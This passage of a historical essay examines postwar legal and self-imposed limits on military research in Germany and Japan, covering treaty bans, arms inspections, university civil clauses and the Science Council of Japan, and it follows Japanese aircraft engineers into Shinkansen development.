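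| Germany: treaty on unification, 1990 | Making, possessing or controlling atomic, biological or chemical weapons | No inspectors of its own | Agreement of the parties |

Only the Atomic Energy Basic Act explicitly restricts research. The German limits begin at development or manufacture, a much later stage than under Law No. 25.

### What West Germany gave up in 1954

In London on 3 October 1954, Adenauer made the central German promise, that West Germany would not make atomic, chemical or biological weapons in its territory. West Germany also gave up making long-range and guided missiles, influence mines (which ships set off without touching them), larger warships and strategic bombers. The Paris protocols, printed in full in the UK Treaty Series' *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (1955), made these commitments treaty law.

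In the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), West Germany renounced only the manufacture of atomic weapons, and only inside the country. An editorial note in German History in Documents and Images overstates this by listing development and use as well. The definitions also exempted everything used for "scientific, medical and industrial research in the fields of pure and applied science". A chemist could legally study a new nerve agent, because chemicals counted as weapons only above the quantities needed for peaceful civilian purposes. An engineer could build the supersonic wind tunnel that Law No. 25 had forbidden.

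In November 1954 Woodrow Wyatt, a British Labour MP, pointed out that the protocols did not specifically limit West German stocks of atomic weapons. Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, replied that the inspectorate's general powers were enough (Hansard, 1954). In 1959 another MP warned that nothing prevented West Germany from making nuclear weapons jointly with France on French soil and importing them (Hansard, 1959).

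The two governments had already tried something close to this. Raflik recounts in *Arms control* that the French and German defence ministers signed a secret agreement on 17 January 1957 to cooperate on weapons of every kind, including atomic ones. In November the French defence minister, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, proposed that German researchers work with French scientists in French institutions, and on the 25th France, Germany and Italy signed another secret agreement. They told their other treaty partners only afterwards. The treaty would not have stopped the nuclear cooperation, which ended because Charles de Gaulle cancelled it when he returned to power in 1958.

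Adenauer also saw the promise as less permanent than its text implied. He wrote in his memoirs that Dulles had told him in London that it held only as long as circumstances stayed the same, a general doctrine of international law. Adenauer's account is self-serving, but it shows how he wanted Germans to read the commitment.

### The inspectors and what they could see

To check the promise, the Paris protocols created an Agency for the Control of Armaments under the Western European Union, a defence organisation of seven countries. The agency also counted the other members' heavy weapons on the European mainland, so that West Germany would not be the only country under inspection. Its inspectors were supposed to have free access on demand and to make irregular test checks instead of routine visits. But the protocols applied inspection to finished weapons and components, "not to processes",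 and excluded civilian products, so the inspectors had little reason to enter a research laboratory.

The Western European Union's *Note d'information sur l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'UEO* (1971) gives the arms control agency's own account of its first fifteen years. The agency had about fifty staff, some twenty of them experts, and had made about 850 inspections, roughly one a week across all the member countries. Three experts normally went on each inspection, first checking the accounts and then counting the stock. Where a weapon had no civilian counterpart, they looked for signs of forbidden production. The agency always told the national authorities of inspections in advance.

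The British minister Edward Heath explained in Hansard (1961) that a convention of December 1957 would give surprise inspections of private factories a proper legal basis. Every member had to ratify it. Verdragenbank's *Convention concerning measures to be taken by member States* (1957), a Dutch government treaty record, lists ratifications by six of the seven countries between 1960 and 1966, including West Germany in July 1961, but none by France. France had been the country most afraid of German rearmament, but by not ratifying the convention it blocked the power to inspect for it without warning.

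In May 1960 a British minister nonetheless assured the Commons that the agency made frequent inspections, had found none of the forbidden weapons in production in West Germany, and had confirmed that nobody was making atomic weapons (Hansard, 1960). Two years later another minister admitted that the agency had no experts in nuclear weapons or delivery systems, according to Hansard's *Western European Union Armaments Control*. In December 1968 the government said that the agency did not check atomic weapons at all (Hansard, 1968). Western European Union's *Activities of the Armaments Control Agency of WEU* (1972) shows that the agency did not control biological weapons either.

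The agency's clean record is therefore fairly good evidence that West Germany complied on missiles, ships and perhaps chemical weapons, but almost no evidence that it complied on biological ones. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, provided better assurance about nuclear weapons, since its inspectors accounted for nuclear material in civilian plants. No evidence of a West German programme to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons has emerged since. Raflik credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany, and found that most of its disputes were with France and Britain. France refused to let it inspect French nuclear weapons, and Britain kept it away from depots that the British said belonged to NATO.

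### Amendment by vote

The Paris protocols provided no way to drop the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons. But the Western European Union's council could amend or cancel the ban on missiles, mines, warships and bombers by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander in Europe recommended it.

By December 1959 West Germany had asked three times for changes to the limits, and the council had exempted guided anti-tank missiles (Hansard, 1959). In May 1961 the council dropped the ban on influence mines and allowed eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons, twice the original limit (Hansard, 1961). By October 1963 the council had amended the limits six times, raising the one for submarines from 350 tons to 450 and allowing six submarines of up to 1,000 tons (Hansard, 1963). It cancelled all the warship limits on 21 July 1980 (Hansard, 1980) and removed the last restrictions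 on missiles and bombers in 1984.

The council never relaxed the ban on the other three classes. That must be partly because those weapons were more destructive, but the procedure also mattered. NATO could request bigger German destroyers through an established process, whereas a German government that wanted nuclear weapons would have had to renegotiate the whole settlement with its neighbours.

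Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954) allowed members to leave after fifty years by giving a year's notice. They gave notice in 2010, after the European Union and NATO had taken over the organisation's work. UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* (1954) records French withdrawal from the arms protocol as effective on 30 June 2011. By then Germany had accepted the treaty's strictest limit in other treaties as well, so that limit still applied.

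### German criminal law and the treaty of 1990

Article 26 of the Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, prohibits preparing a war of aggression and requires federal permission to make, transport or trade weapons of war. It doesn't mention research, and Article 5 protects the freedom of science. Parliament implemented Article 26 through the War Weapons Control Act of 1961, which set up a licensing system. The Act's list of atomic, biological and chemical weapons copied the research exemption from the Paris protocols almost word for word.

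The Act did not stop German companies from helping other countries make chemical weapons. In the 1980s the chemical company Imhausen played a leading part in building a poison gas plant at Rabta in Libya, which the Libyans described as a pharmaceutical factory. The Trench (2018) recounts that the American government made the matter public out of frustration with German inaction, and calls the affair probably the best documented case of chemical weapons proliferation. A German court sent the head of Imhausen to prison in 1990.

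That year parliament rewrote the Act and made it a crime to develop, produce or trade atomic, biological or chemical weapons, or to help someone else do so. The law now covered Germans working abroad. Parliament made an exception for nuclear weapons under the control of NATO members, since American warheads were stationed in Germany. It kept the exemption for research, so prosecutors and courts must decide in each case where research ends and development begins.

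The two German states made a broader promise at unification, in a treaty they signed with France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States in Moscow on 12 September 1990. In Article 3 they reaffirmed their renunciation of "the manufacture and possession of and control over" the three classes of weapon, and declared that the united Germany would keep to it. The promise covered possession and was not confined to German territory, which closed the gap that Wyatt had seen in 1954. It has no expiry date or withdrawal clause. The treaty did not set up inspections either, but other agreements did. International inspectors check German nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which West Germany ratified in 1975, and chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nobody inspects for biological weapons, because the convention that bans them set up no inspectorate.

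### Japan's limits and the word "peaceful"

Americans on MacArthur's staff largely drafted Japan's constitution, which took effect in May 1947. In Article 9 the Japanese people renounce war and the use of force to settle international disputes, and promise never to maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". Japanese governments have taken "war potential" to mean military strength beyond the minimum needed for self-defence. If they had read the phrase as broadly as the Allied planners did, the article might have covered a good deal of research.

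The Atomic Energy Basic Act of December 1955 was much more specific. It confined atomic energy research, development and use to peaceful purposes, and required the work to be democratic and independent and its results to be public. Japanese scientists had campaigned for these last three conditions. The publication requirement also helps control weapons work, since a secret weapons project would break the law even if nobody could prove its purpose. Japan has also accepted international inspection, first under agreements with its nuclear suppliers and then under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it ratified in 1976.

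The other two limits are political commitments, backed by parliamentary resolutions that carry no penalty. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament in December 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let them into the country, and the lower house endorsed these three principles in a November 1971 resolution. In May 1969 the house had resolved that Japan should launch objects into space only for peaceful purposes. At the time, ministers and legislators understood "peaceful" to mean non-military, which was stricter than the common international view that any non-aggressive use is peaceful.

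### Changing the meaning and keeping the words

Japan has never amended Article 9, but its governments have reinterpreted it to permit more. In 1954 the government explained that the article allowed the new Self-Defense Forces because a country may keep the minimum force it needs to defend itself. The courts largely avoided the question. A district court ruled the forces unconstitutional in 1973, but a higher court overturned the ruling, and the Supreme Court ended the case in 1982 without deciding whether the forces were constitutional. In July 2014 the cabinet of Shinzo Abe decided that Japan could also use force to help an ally under attack, if the attack threatened Japan's own survival. Earlier governments had said for decades that the constitution forbade this. In December 2022 the cabinet approved long-range missiles able to strike targets in enemy territory.

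The space resolution weakened in a similar way. In 1985 the government decided that the Self-Defense Forces could use satellites of a kind already in general use, which let them receive signals from an American military satellite. After North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, the government ordered its own reconnaissance satellites and described them as serving disaster relief as well as defence. Neither step changed the resolution's 1969 wording. The Basic Space Law of 2008 then required space development to contribute to national security while following the pacifism of the constitution. In practice, the limit on Japan's space activities had changed from "non-military" to "non-aggressive" use. In 2012 parliament removed the phrase limiting the national space agency's work to peaceful purposes from the agency's statute.

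In June 2012, as part of the reforms that followed the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament added a paragraph to the Atomic Energy Basic Act listing the aims of nuclear safety, including protecting life, the environment and national security. Critics in Japan and South Korea feared that this could lead to nuclear weapons. The law's defenders answered that it referred to guarding nuclear material against theft and diversion. Their reading is the more natural one, because the paragraph concerns safety and the Act still limits atomic energy to peaceful purposes. But a future government could try to use the words "national security" as the space ministries had used "general use".

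The third non-nuclear principle may never have worked as the public believed. In 2010 an expert panel appointed by the Foreign Ministry concluded that Tokyo had tacitly allowed American ships carrying nuclear weapons to call at Japanese ports.

These cases suggest that limits with detailed wording last longer than those that rely on a single broad term, though there are too few cases to prove it. German governments had to ask their allies publicly for each increase in warship tonnage, whereas a Japanese cabinet could reinterpret "peaceful" or "war potential" on its own. The stakes also differed, since no Japanese government has wanted nuclear weapons strongly enough to test whether the Basic Act would stop it, while several wanted military satellites.

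### The position in late 2026

In Germany the 1990 treaty, Article 26 and the War Weapons Control Act remain in force. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in February 2026 that he had begun talks with France about European nuclear deterrence and that Germany would keep to its legal obligations. French weapons under French command would be compatible with those obligations. German researchers may work on rockets, aircraft, radar and nuclear physics. The main legal limit on their laboratory work is the ban on developing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though some universities set stricter rules.

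Japan still has the 1947 text of Article 9, because no amendment has ever reached a referendum. Atomic research must still be peaceful, but military space research is legal. The third non-nuclear principle, which bars nuclear weapons from entering Japan, looks the least secure of Japan's limits. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had argued that refusing entry to American nuclear weapons was unrealistic for a country that relies on them. In November 2025 she declined to promise parliament that the principles would survive in the new national security strategy, which her government planned to finish by the end of 2026. Changing the principles would require neither a referendum nor a vote on a new law.

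## Limits that universities and science bodies set for themselves

German and Japanese law has left universities free to do most kinds of military research since the 1950s, but many have chosen not to. The Science Council of Japan, the country's national academy, asked scientists to refuse such research. In Germany, roughly a sixth of universities and colleges have adopted a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a rule that limits them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. Most of these limits carry no sanction, so they are not legal mandates.

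Self-imposed limits work mainly through administrative approval and social pressure. An outside funder normally signs a contract with the university, so an administrator has to approve it and can refuse it or send it to a committee. Researchers who expect trouble from colleagues and students may never apply for the funding. But the people who adopt such a rule can usually repeal it at a single meeting, and it does not bind companies or independent institutes, even nearby ones.

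### The Science Council's three statements

Japan created the Science Council in 1949, during the occupation. Its 210 members and roughly 2,000 associates represent about 840,000 scientists, according to France Diplomatie's *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*, a French government note.

In 1950 the Council declared that scientists would never take part in research for the purpose of war. In 1967 it declared that they would not do research for military purposes. The Japan Times (2017) explained both vows as a response to scientists' cooperation with the government during the war. The second also followed the news that the American army had been funding Japanese universities and an academic conference. Its wording was broader because military purposes include defence, even in a country that has no intention of going to war. The Council did not ask universities in either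 statement to set up a committee or turn down particular funders. It made a promise on behalf of individual scientists and had no means of holding them to it.

The statements became a practical problem in 2015, when the Defence Ministry began paying outside researchers for basic research through its National Security Technology Research Promotion Fund. In June 2016 the Council set up a committee on the subject, chaired by Atsushi Sugita of Hosei University. Komorida's *The Socience Counsil of Japan on ATLA research fund, Ministry of Defense* lists the committee's questions, including how far circumstances had changed since 1950 and 1967, what to do about dual-use technology, and whether defence money would make science less open.

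The result was the Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security*, which its executive council adopted on 24 March 2017. The Council reaffirmed the two earlier vows and criticised the fund for giving government officials too much influence over research. It asked universities to review the technical and ethical side of any proposal that might count as military security research, but did not tell them to avoid the fund's money. It also asked academic societies to consider guidelines for their fields.

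The Council reasoned that scientists can't control what others later do with their results, so they should be careful at the start about whose money they take. Law No. 25, by contrast, required officials to judge a project's subject and purpose. A university administrator can check a funder's name much more easily than a researcher's purpose, but checking funders misses research useful to the military that a civilian ministry pays for.

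### What Japanese universities did

The Defence Ministry had tried to answer the objections in advance. According to Nishiyama's *Academic Research for Defense* (2021), it promised that it would not restrict publication, give researchers secret material or classify their results, and that its programme officers would not interfere in the research. Small projects can receive up to 13 million or 52 million yen a year, and large ones up to 2 billion yen over five years.

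But the Defence Ministry's idea of basic research is narrower than Law No. 25's definition of fundamental research. Its *Guide to the Security Technology Research Promotion Programme* excludes purely academic research that seeks only truth, and gives the programme's aim as securing Japan's technological superiority. The ministry wants projects to go as far as showing that an idea is feasible and useful. An Allied official in 1946 might well have classed some of these projects as applied research.

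The table shows the fund's budget and the number of applications led by universities, a category in which the Defence Ministry includes technical colleges and shared research institutes. The budgets come from the ministry's *Overview of the Security Technology Research Promotion Programme*, and the application counts come from its yearly notices.

| Fiscal year | Budget, billion yen | University applications |
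|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 |
| 2019 to 2022 | 9.5 to 10.1 a year | About 10 a year |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 |

The largest early fall in university applications, from 58 to 23, came in the spring of 2016, before the Council had set up its committee, so the 2017 statement can't have caused it. Public criticism of the fund may have discouraged applicants, and so may the low acceptance rate. Asonuma (2015), an official at the ministry's procurement agency, reported that the ministry had accepted nine of the 109 applications that the first call drew from all sources.

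Better evidence that the Council's statement had an effect comes from 2017, when the budget rose eighteenfold and applications from companies went from 10 to 55, but university applications stayed flat. They then nearly halved the following year. Companies are a useful comparison group because the statement was not addressed to them, but the comparison is rough, since much of the new money was for large projects that may have suited companies better. Some individual decisions also suggest an effect. Hokkaido University had won a grant in 2016 for research on using small bubbles to reduce the drag on ships' hulls, and in 2018 it gave up the remaining money out of respect for the statement. Other universities interpreted their principles more loosely. The University of Tsukuba announced in 2018 that it would do no military research, but won a large grant from the fund the next year on the view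 that basic research of this kind was not military.

The restraint lasted about five years. By 2025 universities were submitting twice as many applications as in the fund's first year, and they accounted for 36 per cent of the 340 applications listed in the Defence Ministry's *Applications for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The budget had hardly changed since 2017, so more money cannot explain the increase. Possible causes include Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the much more ambitious defence strategy that the Japanese government adopted that December, and a shortage of research money at many universities. The Council had also softened its position. In July 2022 its president, the physicist Takaaki Kajita, told the government that it was no longer possible to divide research simply into dual-use and other work. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but the 2017 text did not change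 while universities were returning to the fund.

AI is among the subjects the Defence Ministry most wants researched. It is listed first of the 23 in the ministry's *Draft Research Themes for the Fiscal Year 2026 Call*. The others include the control of several drones at once, cybersecurity and computing devices.

The fund is also no longer the main way the ministry can benefit from outside research. Under a separate scheme, officials pick out projects already funded by other ministries that match defence needs, and keep the Defence Ministry informed of the results. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Initiatives to Strengthen the Comprehensive Defence System (Research and Development)* lists 90 such projects for 2026 in energy, sensing and computing alone, with budgets totalling about 130 billion yen, more than eleven times the size of the fund in 2025. Many belong to national research institutes,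 but a university scientist working on one could follow all of the Council's advice about funders and still be doing research that the Defence Ministry had chosen.

### The Council's new legal form

Relations between the Council and the government had broken down in October 2020, when Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the 105 members it had nominated and would not give reasons. Politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party complained at the time about its attitude to defence research, and the party began to discuss changing the Council's status.

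In June 2025 parliament passed a law turning the Council from a state body into a separate corporation from 1 October 2026. It raised the number of members from 210 to 250 and ended their appointment by the prime minister, which the government presented as greater independence. But under the law the prime minister appoints the Council's auditors, and a committee in the Cabinet Office evaluates its work. Manabu Sakai, the minister in charge, told parliament in May 2025 that the Council would be able to dismiss members who kept repeating particular ideological or partisan claims. Critics took this as a warning about subjects such as military research.

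The law also dropped the preamble of the 1948 act, in which the Council pledged to contribute to Japan's peaceful reconstruction and the welfare of humanity. Kimoto, a historian of science, regards the statements of 1950 and 1967 as summaries of that preamble. The statements had no legal force, so parliament had nothing to repeal. Members of the new corporation can reaffirm them, rewrite them or leave them alone, but they can no longer appeal to the preamble as part of the act they work under.

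### German civil clauses

The earliest German civil clause dates from 1956, when the Allies insisted on a peaceful-purposes clause in the founding contract of the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe. The University of Bremen adopted the first clause at a university in 1986. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment that grew out of the university's left-wing identity. Goessner (2025), a critic of military influence on education, estimates that about 70 universities and colleges have a clause. This is the best available figure, but it is rough because institutions differ in what they call a clause.

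The stricter clauses have similar wording. Kassel's, in force until November 2026, committed research, development, teaching and study exclusively to peaceful goals, and they were supposed to serve civilian purposes. Other universities chose softer wording. The senate of the University of Cologne, its main elected body, resolved in 2015 that the university should contribute to "sustainability, peace and democracy in the world". Supporters in the Arbeitskreis Zivilklausel der Universität zu Köln celebrated this as a peace clause in *Senat der Universität Köln beschließt Friedensklausel*, but it would be difficult to refuse a contract on that basis.

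Some state parliaments have written the clauses into law. After repeated disputes over cooperation with arms companies, Bremen added the peaceful-purposes rule to its higher education law in 2015. North Rhine-Westphalia did something similar in 2014 but removed the rule in 2019, after a change of government.

Breaking a civil clause rarely has formal consequences. The Technical University of Darmstadt refers doubtful projects to its ethics committee, but many clauses name nobody to investigate a complaint. Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel* (2026), part of a staff campaign, proposed keeping the clause and adding an elected ethics commission whose decisions would bind the university. German law also makes strict enforcement harder, because it generally entitles professors to accept outside money for research as long as they do their other duties. Accusations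 of breaking a clause are therefore mostly settled by argument in the university senate and the local newspapers.

Documented cases of plainly military funding at a university with a civil clause are scarce. Clauses may deter such projects, or universities may describe them in civilian terms, and defence contracts are often confidential. In 2011 the Bremen space company OHB, which had built radar reconnaissance satellites for the German armed forces, offered to fund a professorship in space technology at the city's university. Opponents thought that taking the money would breach the university's clause, and the head of OHB thought the clause should be abolished. The university senate reaffirmed it in early 2012. Whether the professorship breached the clause depended on whether the clause covered the source of the money or only the subject of the research.

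When Karlsruhe's nuclear research centre merged with the city's university in 2009, the peaceful-purposes clause continued to apply only to the former centre's work. In a student vote that January, 63 per cent wanted to extend it to the university side, but the state declined. University engineers went on doing research for the Defence Ministry, some of it on military radio. This broke no rule, because a clause that covers part of an institution only limits which of its staff may take a military contract.

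### Bavaria's ban on civil clauses

In July 2024 Bavaria's parliament passed a law to support the armed forces. One provision allows the use of research results for military purposes and forbids universities to restrict research to civilian uses. According to Goessner, no Bavarian university had such a restriction when the law passed. Another provision called on universities to cooperate with the armed forces, and required them to do so if the armed forces asked and the state's science ministry found it necessary for national security. Universität Bayern, the association of the state's universities, broadly agreed with the government's view of the security situation and of the need for universities to cooperate.

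A teachers' union and many individuals challenged the law through a Bavarian procedure that lets anyone ask the state's constitutional court to strike down a law. On 3 March 2026, the court struck down the requirement to cooperate because defence is a matter for the federal parliament, but it let the general call to cooperate stand (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026).

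The judges declined to rule on whether the ban on civil clauses was constitutional, so it remains in force. They read it as giving individual scientists more freedom, because it stops a university from preventing researchers who want to put their own results to military use from doing so. The claimants argued that the ban takes away a university's right to govern itself, but the judges held that only a holder of that right could complain, and no university or faculty was among the claimants. A Bavarian university that wanted a clause could therefore still bring a case. The union counted the ruling as a success overall, and GEW Bayern welcomed it in *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) for strengthening academic freedom.

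In 1946 the Allies forbade German professors to do military research, but the Bavarian law prevents a university from banning such research, even if most of its professors want a ban.

### Retreat in 2026

Higher education is mainly a matter for the German states, so federal politicians can press universities to drop civil clauses but cannot order them to. The 2025 coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and to civilian-military research partnerships. The German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents 272 institutions, was more cautious. Its *Zur sicherheitsrelevanten Forschung und Entwicklung an Hochschulen* (April 2026) left each university to decide what to contribute, and recommended an open, university-wide debate wherever security research conflicts with a civil clause.

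Several institutions then had that debate, some more openly than others. Paderborn's senate changed its clause on 8 July. *Stellungnahme Zivilklausel* (Studierendenparlament der Universität Paderborn, 2026), a statement by the student parliament, said the change effectively abolished the clause and complained that the process had been opaque. In the same month, ntv's *Diese Hochschulen in Hessen halten an Zivilklausel fest* (2026) counted four universities in the state of Hesse with a clause, one of which, Kassel, was considering changing its own.

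The dispute was much louder at Kassel, where the region's large arms industry is expanding. In a student ballot, 82 per cent of those voting wanted to keep the civil clause. *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (Zivile Uni Kassel, 2026) reports that hundreds of employees, nearly 50 of them professors, signed a petition to keep it. The senate nevertheless voted on 4 November to change it. According to *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* (Hog, 2026), published on the eve of the vote, the new version no longer expressly rules out military research. It encourages staff to contribute to peaceful coexistence and to be aware of how hard it is to separate civilian from potentially military uses. Students occupied university premises in protest.

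Bremen may be the next to lose its clause. On 3 December 2026 the Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP announced a court challenge to the clause in the state's higher education law. Henrike Müller, the Green politician who proposed adding it to the law in 2015, is now the state's science minister and also wants to abolish it. The clause dates from 1986 and is in a statute, which makes it about the most firmly established in Germany, but it is at risk because the people who supported it have changed their minds.

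### The arguments over refusing military research

Both sides in Germany appeal to academic freedom, which Article 5 of the Basic Law protects. Opponents of the clauses say this freedom belongs to the individual researcher and a senate majority shouldn't limit it. The Bavarian judges took much the same view. Stephan Theobald, an engineer on Kassel's senate, also spoke about academic freedom and university autonomy when he explained the change on the university's podcast, Universität Kassel's *Zivilklausel*, and asked people not to question the senate's legitimacy. Supporters answer that military money also brings restrictions. Scientists for Future's *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026) warns of publication bans, funders who steer the choice of topics, and researchers who censor themselves. The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group, goes further in *Kriegsrelevante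 Forschung an deutschen Universitäten*, arguing that a clause doesn't restrict freedom at all because it carries out the constitution's commitment to peace. That claim seems too strong, because even a clause that serves peace can make a researcher lose a contract.

The argument for defence research has become much stronger since 2022. Its supporters say that Germany needs better weapons, that universities train the engineers who will build them, and that public institutions in a democracy should help its armed forces. The rectors accept much of this, but they also count social science, languages and peace research as contributions to security. Nina Blasse of the Kassel campaign replied that a purely military view of security crowds out other ways of resolving conflict, and that Kassel, which was destroyed in the Second World War, was the wrong place to give up the clause.

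People disagree most about dual use. The rectors wrote that the term was losing its precision because almost any research could have both civilian and military applications. If so, a clause either forbids nearly all research or depends on someone's guess about how the research will be used. Stefan Stache, who represents the union list on Kassel's senate, accepted that armies have always found uses for civilian goods, but said that research should be judged by its purpose and that people can tell civilian purposes from military ones.

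Stache is right about many contracts, because an arms company paying for a better gun sight will state that purpose. His test works badly in AI and other parts of computing, where researchers often have no single purpose in mind and a new method can be in a product within a few months. A method for recognising objects in photographs has a real civilian purpose and works just as well in a drone. Allied officials had the same problem with the radio valve. The Science Council's test of who is paying gives a clearer answer for general methods like these, but it is little help in predicting where the work will be used.

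Conscience is the oldest reason for these limits, and the Science Council's vow of 1950 was largely an admission of guilt. Professors can usually turn down military work, but doctoral students and technicians have less choice once their laboratory has signed a contract. A civil clause protects them in a way that a professor's scruples do not. As a compromise, the rectors have suggested that universities share secure research centres for those who wish to do defence research. That would spare most objectors but would not satisfy anyone who thinks a public university should have no part in weapons research.

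Even a clause that everyone obeyed would probably do little to slow military technology. Rieck (2024), in *Zeitenwende?*, a paper for the Christian Democrats' Konrad Adenauer Foundation, complains that clauses put universities at a disadvantage against independent research institutes, which compete for the same work. He adds that poor funding by the states is the larger problem, and that military research can't solve it. Scientists for Future wants most military research to take place outside public universities. Both sides therefore expect the work to go elsewhere, but they disagree over whether that should concern universities.

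## Where the displaced researchers went

Most of the scientists and engineers whose fields the Allies banned stayed in Germany or Japan and found other work, so their later careers are evidence of whether a ban destroys expertise or redirects it. The best known are the Japanese aircraft engineers who joined the national railways and helped develop the Shinkansen, the high-speed train that began running between Tokyo and Osaka in 1964.

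### From the navy to the railways

The Japanese government had no general plan for finding its military engineers new jobs. *Transfer of Engineers in Military Sectors to Civilian Sectors* (Sawai, 2009) reports that most of them relied on former superiors, professors and classmates. *The Engineers of Ex Japanese Military and R&D Activities in Early Postwar Japan* (Noguchi, 2006) describes how aircraft companies had some of their engineers work on saucepans, scooters, bus bodies and farm tools. Others went to carmakers, and *Carmakers owe success to warplanes* (The Japan Times, 2005) credits them with much of that industry's rise. Shinroku Momose, who had designed aircraft at Nakajima, developed the Subaru 360, a small car that sold very well.

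The Railway Technical Research Institute, then part of the Ministry of Transport, hired on a much larger scale, growing from 482 staff in March 1945 to 1,549 in March 1948. It took over the site and about 600 employees of the Central Aviation Research Institute, a government laboratory west of Tokyo. The railway institute's director, Juichiro Nakahara, also hired researchers from the army and navy, and later said he had not wanted such people to end up as black-market porters. The vice-minister of transport, who thought Japan needed to preserve their skills, encouraged him.

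Koyama writes in *From the old military technology in Japan to the railway technology* that in 1945 the institute hired 85 new graduates and 124 people who had graduated earlier, 82 of them from the army, the navy or the aviation institute. Sawai gives the same numbers for the national railways as a whole, and notes that they come from a staff register of August 1950, which omits everyone who had left by then. The figures therefore probably overstate the institute's own hiring of graduates and understate how many military engineers the railways hired. The institute's senior posts are a better guide to the newcomers' influence. In April 1952, 48 of its 71 laboratory heads and senior researchers had joined since the war, including 38 from the army, the navy or the aviation institute.

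The institute disguised some of this hiring. In September 1946 it created a division for ship and harbour engineers, under the chief designer of the battleship Yamato, and three "science" divisions, mostly for people from aviation. Kazuo Horikawa, a navy metallurgist at the institute, recalled that it described the three divisions as basic research because the occupiers had banned aeronautics. Their laboratories studied fluid dynamics, structural strength and combustion. At a discussion group that began in July 1947, one member spoke about calculations for axial compressors, which are a main component of most jet engines but also have industrial uses. Occupation rules banned research on anything related to aircraft, so the talk came at least close to breaking them. But nobody seems to have developed an aircraft or an engine there, and the institute apparently used the label to keep skilled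 people together.

The occupiers nearly broke up the group anyway. Their purge of public officials covered former military officers, including engineers with technical commissions, but spared civilians who had done the same work for the navy. Horikawa won an award for research on furnace linings in October 1947, received a provisional purge notice the next month and moved to a steel company. In 1949 the American officer in charge of railways, D. R. Shagnon, tried to close the institute. Harry Kelly, the American physicist who advised headquarters on science, and the newly founded Science Council of Japan argued against him. In August the Japanese cabinet agreed to keep the institute, but by then the institute had lost hundreds of researchers and abolished its science divisions.

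### Wing flutter and railway wheels

Tadashi Matsudaira kept his job because he had been a civilian navy engineer. He specialised in flutter, a vibration that grows as a wing draws energy from the air flowing past it, sometimes until the wing breaks, and he had worked on the flutter of the Zero fighter. When he joined the institute in November 1945, he expected something like the navy's laboratories but found a few shabby wooden huts. He set up a group of nine, all from the navy.

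Trains suffered from a vibration called hunting, in which the wheels swing from side to side between the rails. Train wheels are slightly conical, and a solid axle joins each pair. If a pair drifts left, the left wheel rolls on a wider part of its cone and the right wheel on a narrower part, which steers the pair back towards the centre. The pair then overshoots and drifts the other way. At high speed the swings can become violent enough to derail a train.

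Engineers often blamed uneven track, but the English electrical engineer F. W. Carter had published a better explanation in 1916, which Wickens sets out in the *Handbook of Railway Vehicle Dynamics* (2006). Carter considered a bogie, the wheeled frame under a carriage, with its two axles held rigidly. If no outside force acts on it, his equations are:

m y″ + 4f (y′/V − ψ) = 0

I ψ″ + 4f (l² + h²) ψ′/V + 4fλl y/r₀ = 0

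Here y is the bogie's distance from the centre of the track, ψ the angle it has turned, V its speed, m its mass and I its resistance to turning. Primes mark rates of change. The constant f measures how strongly the rail grips a slightly slipping wheel, λ is the slope of the cone, r₀ is the radius of the wheel, l is half the distance between the rails, and h is half the distance between the axles. In the first equation a turned bogie moves sideways, and in the second an off-centre bogie turns back, so each motion drives the other.

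Looking for motions that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(st) combines the two equations into one for s:

mI s⁴ + (4f/V)[m(l² + h²) + I] s³ + (16f²/V²)(l² + h²) s² + 16f²λl/r₀ = 0

This equation has no term in s itself, so some part of the motion must grow, by a rule that the mathematician Edward Routh worked out in 1877. An unrestrained bogie will therefore hunt at any speed, even on perfectly smooth track.

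Matsudaira's group began studying this kind of self-excited vibration after a passenger train derailed and overturned in July 1947. They used calculations and scale models running on rollers to show that hunting came from the vehicle itself. Matsudaira also showed that springs between the wheels and the heavy carriage body could control it. The springs add the missing term, (4f/V)[k₂ + k₁(l² + h²)]s, where k₁ is their stiffness against sideways movement and k₂ their stiffness against turning. Disturbances then die away up to a critical speed. Stiffer springs raise that speed, but only up to an optimum stiffness.

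In the 1950s Matsudaira's group used this kind of analysis to choose the suspension for the Shinkansen's bogies, then tested the bogies on rollers and on track. Matsudaira reported in *Hunting Problem of High-Speed Railway Vehicles with Special Reference to Bogie Design* that a prototype ran very steadily at 246 km/h. The trains were designed for a top service speed of 210 km/h.

Tadanao Miki, who had designed a navy bomber and the Ohka, a rocket-propelled suicide glider, used aircraft design methods to make railway carriages lighter. His wind-tunnel tests helped determine the shape of the Shinkansen's nose and the position of the arms that collect its current. Kazuo Nakamura, a former wing designer at Nakajima, had made strain gauges by 1949. These measure how much a part stretches under load, and railway engineers used them to find where they could safely remove weight. Carmakers including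 Toyota also asked him for measurements.

### How much credit the aircraft engineers deserve

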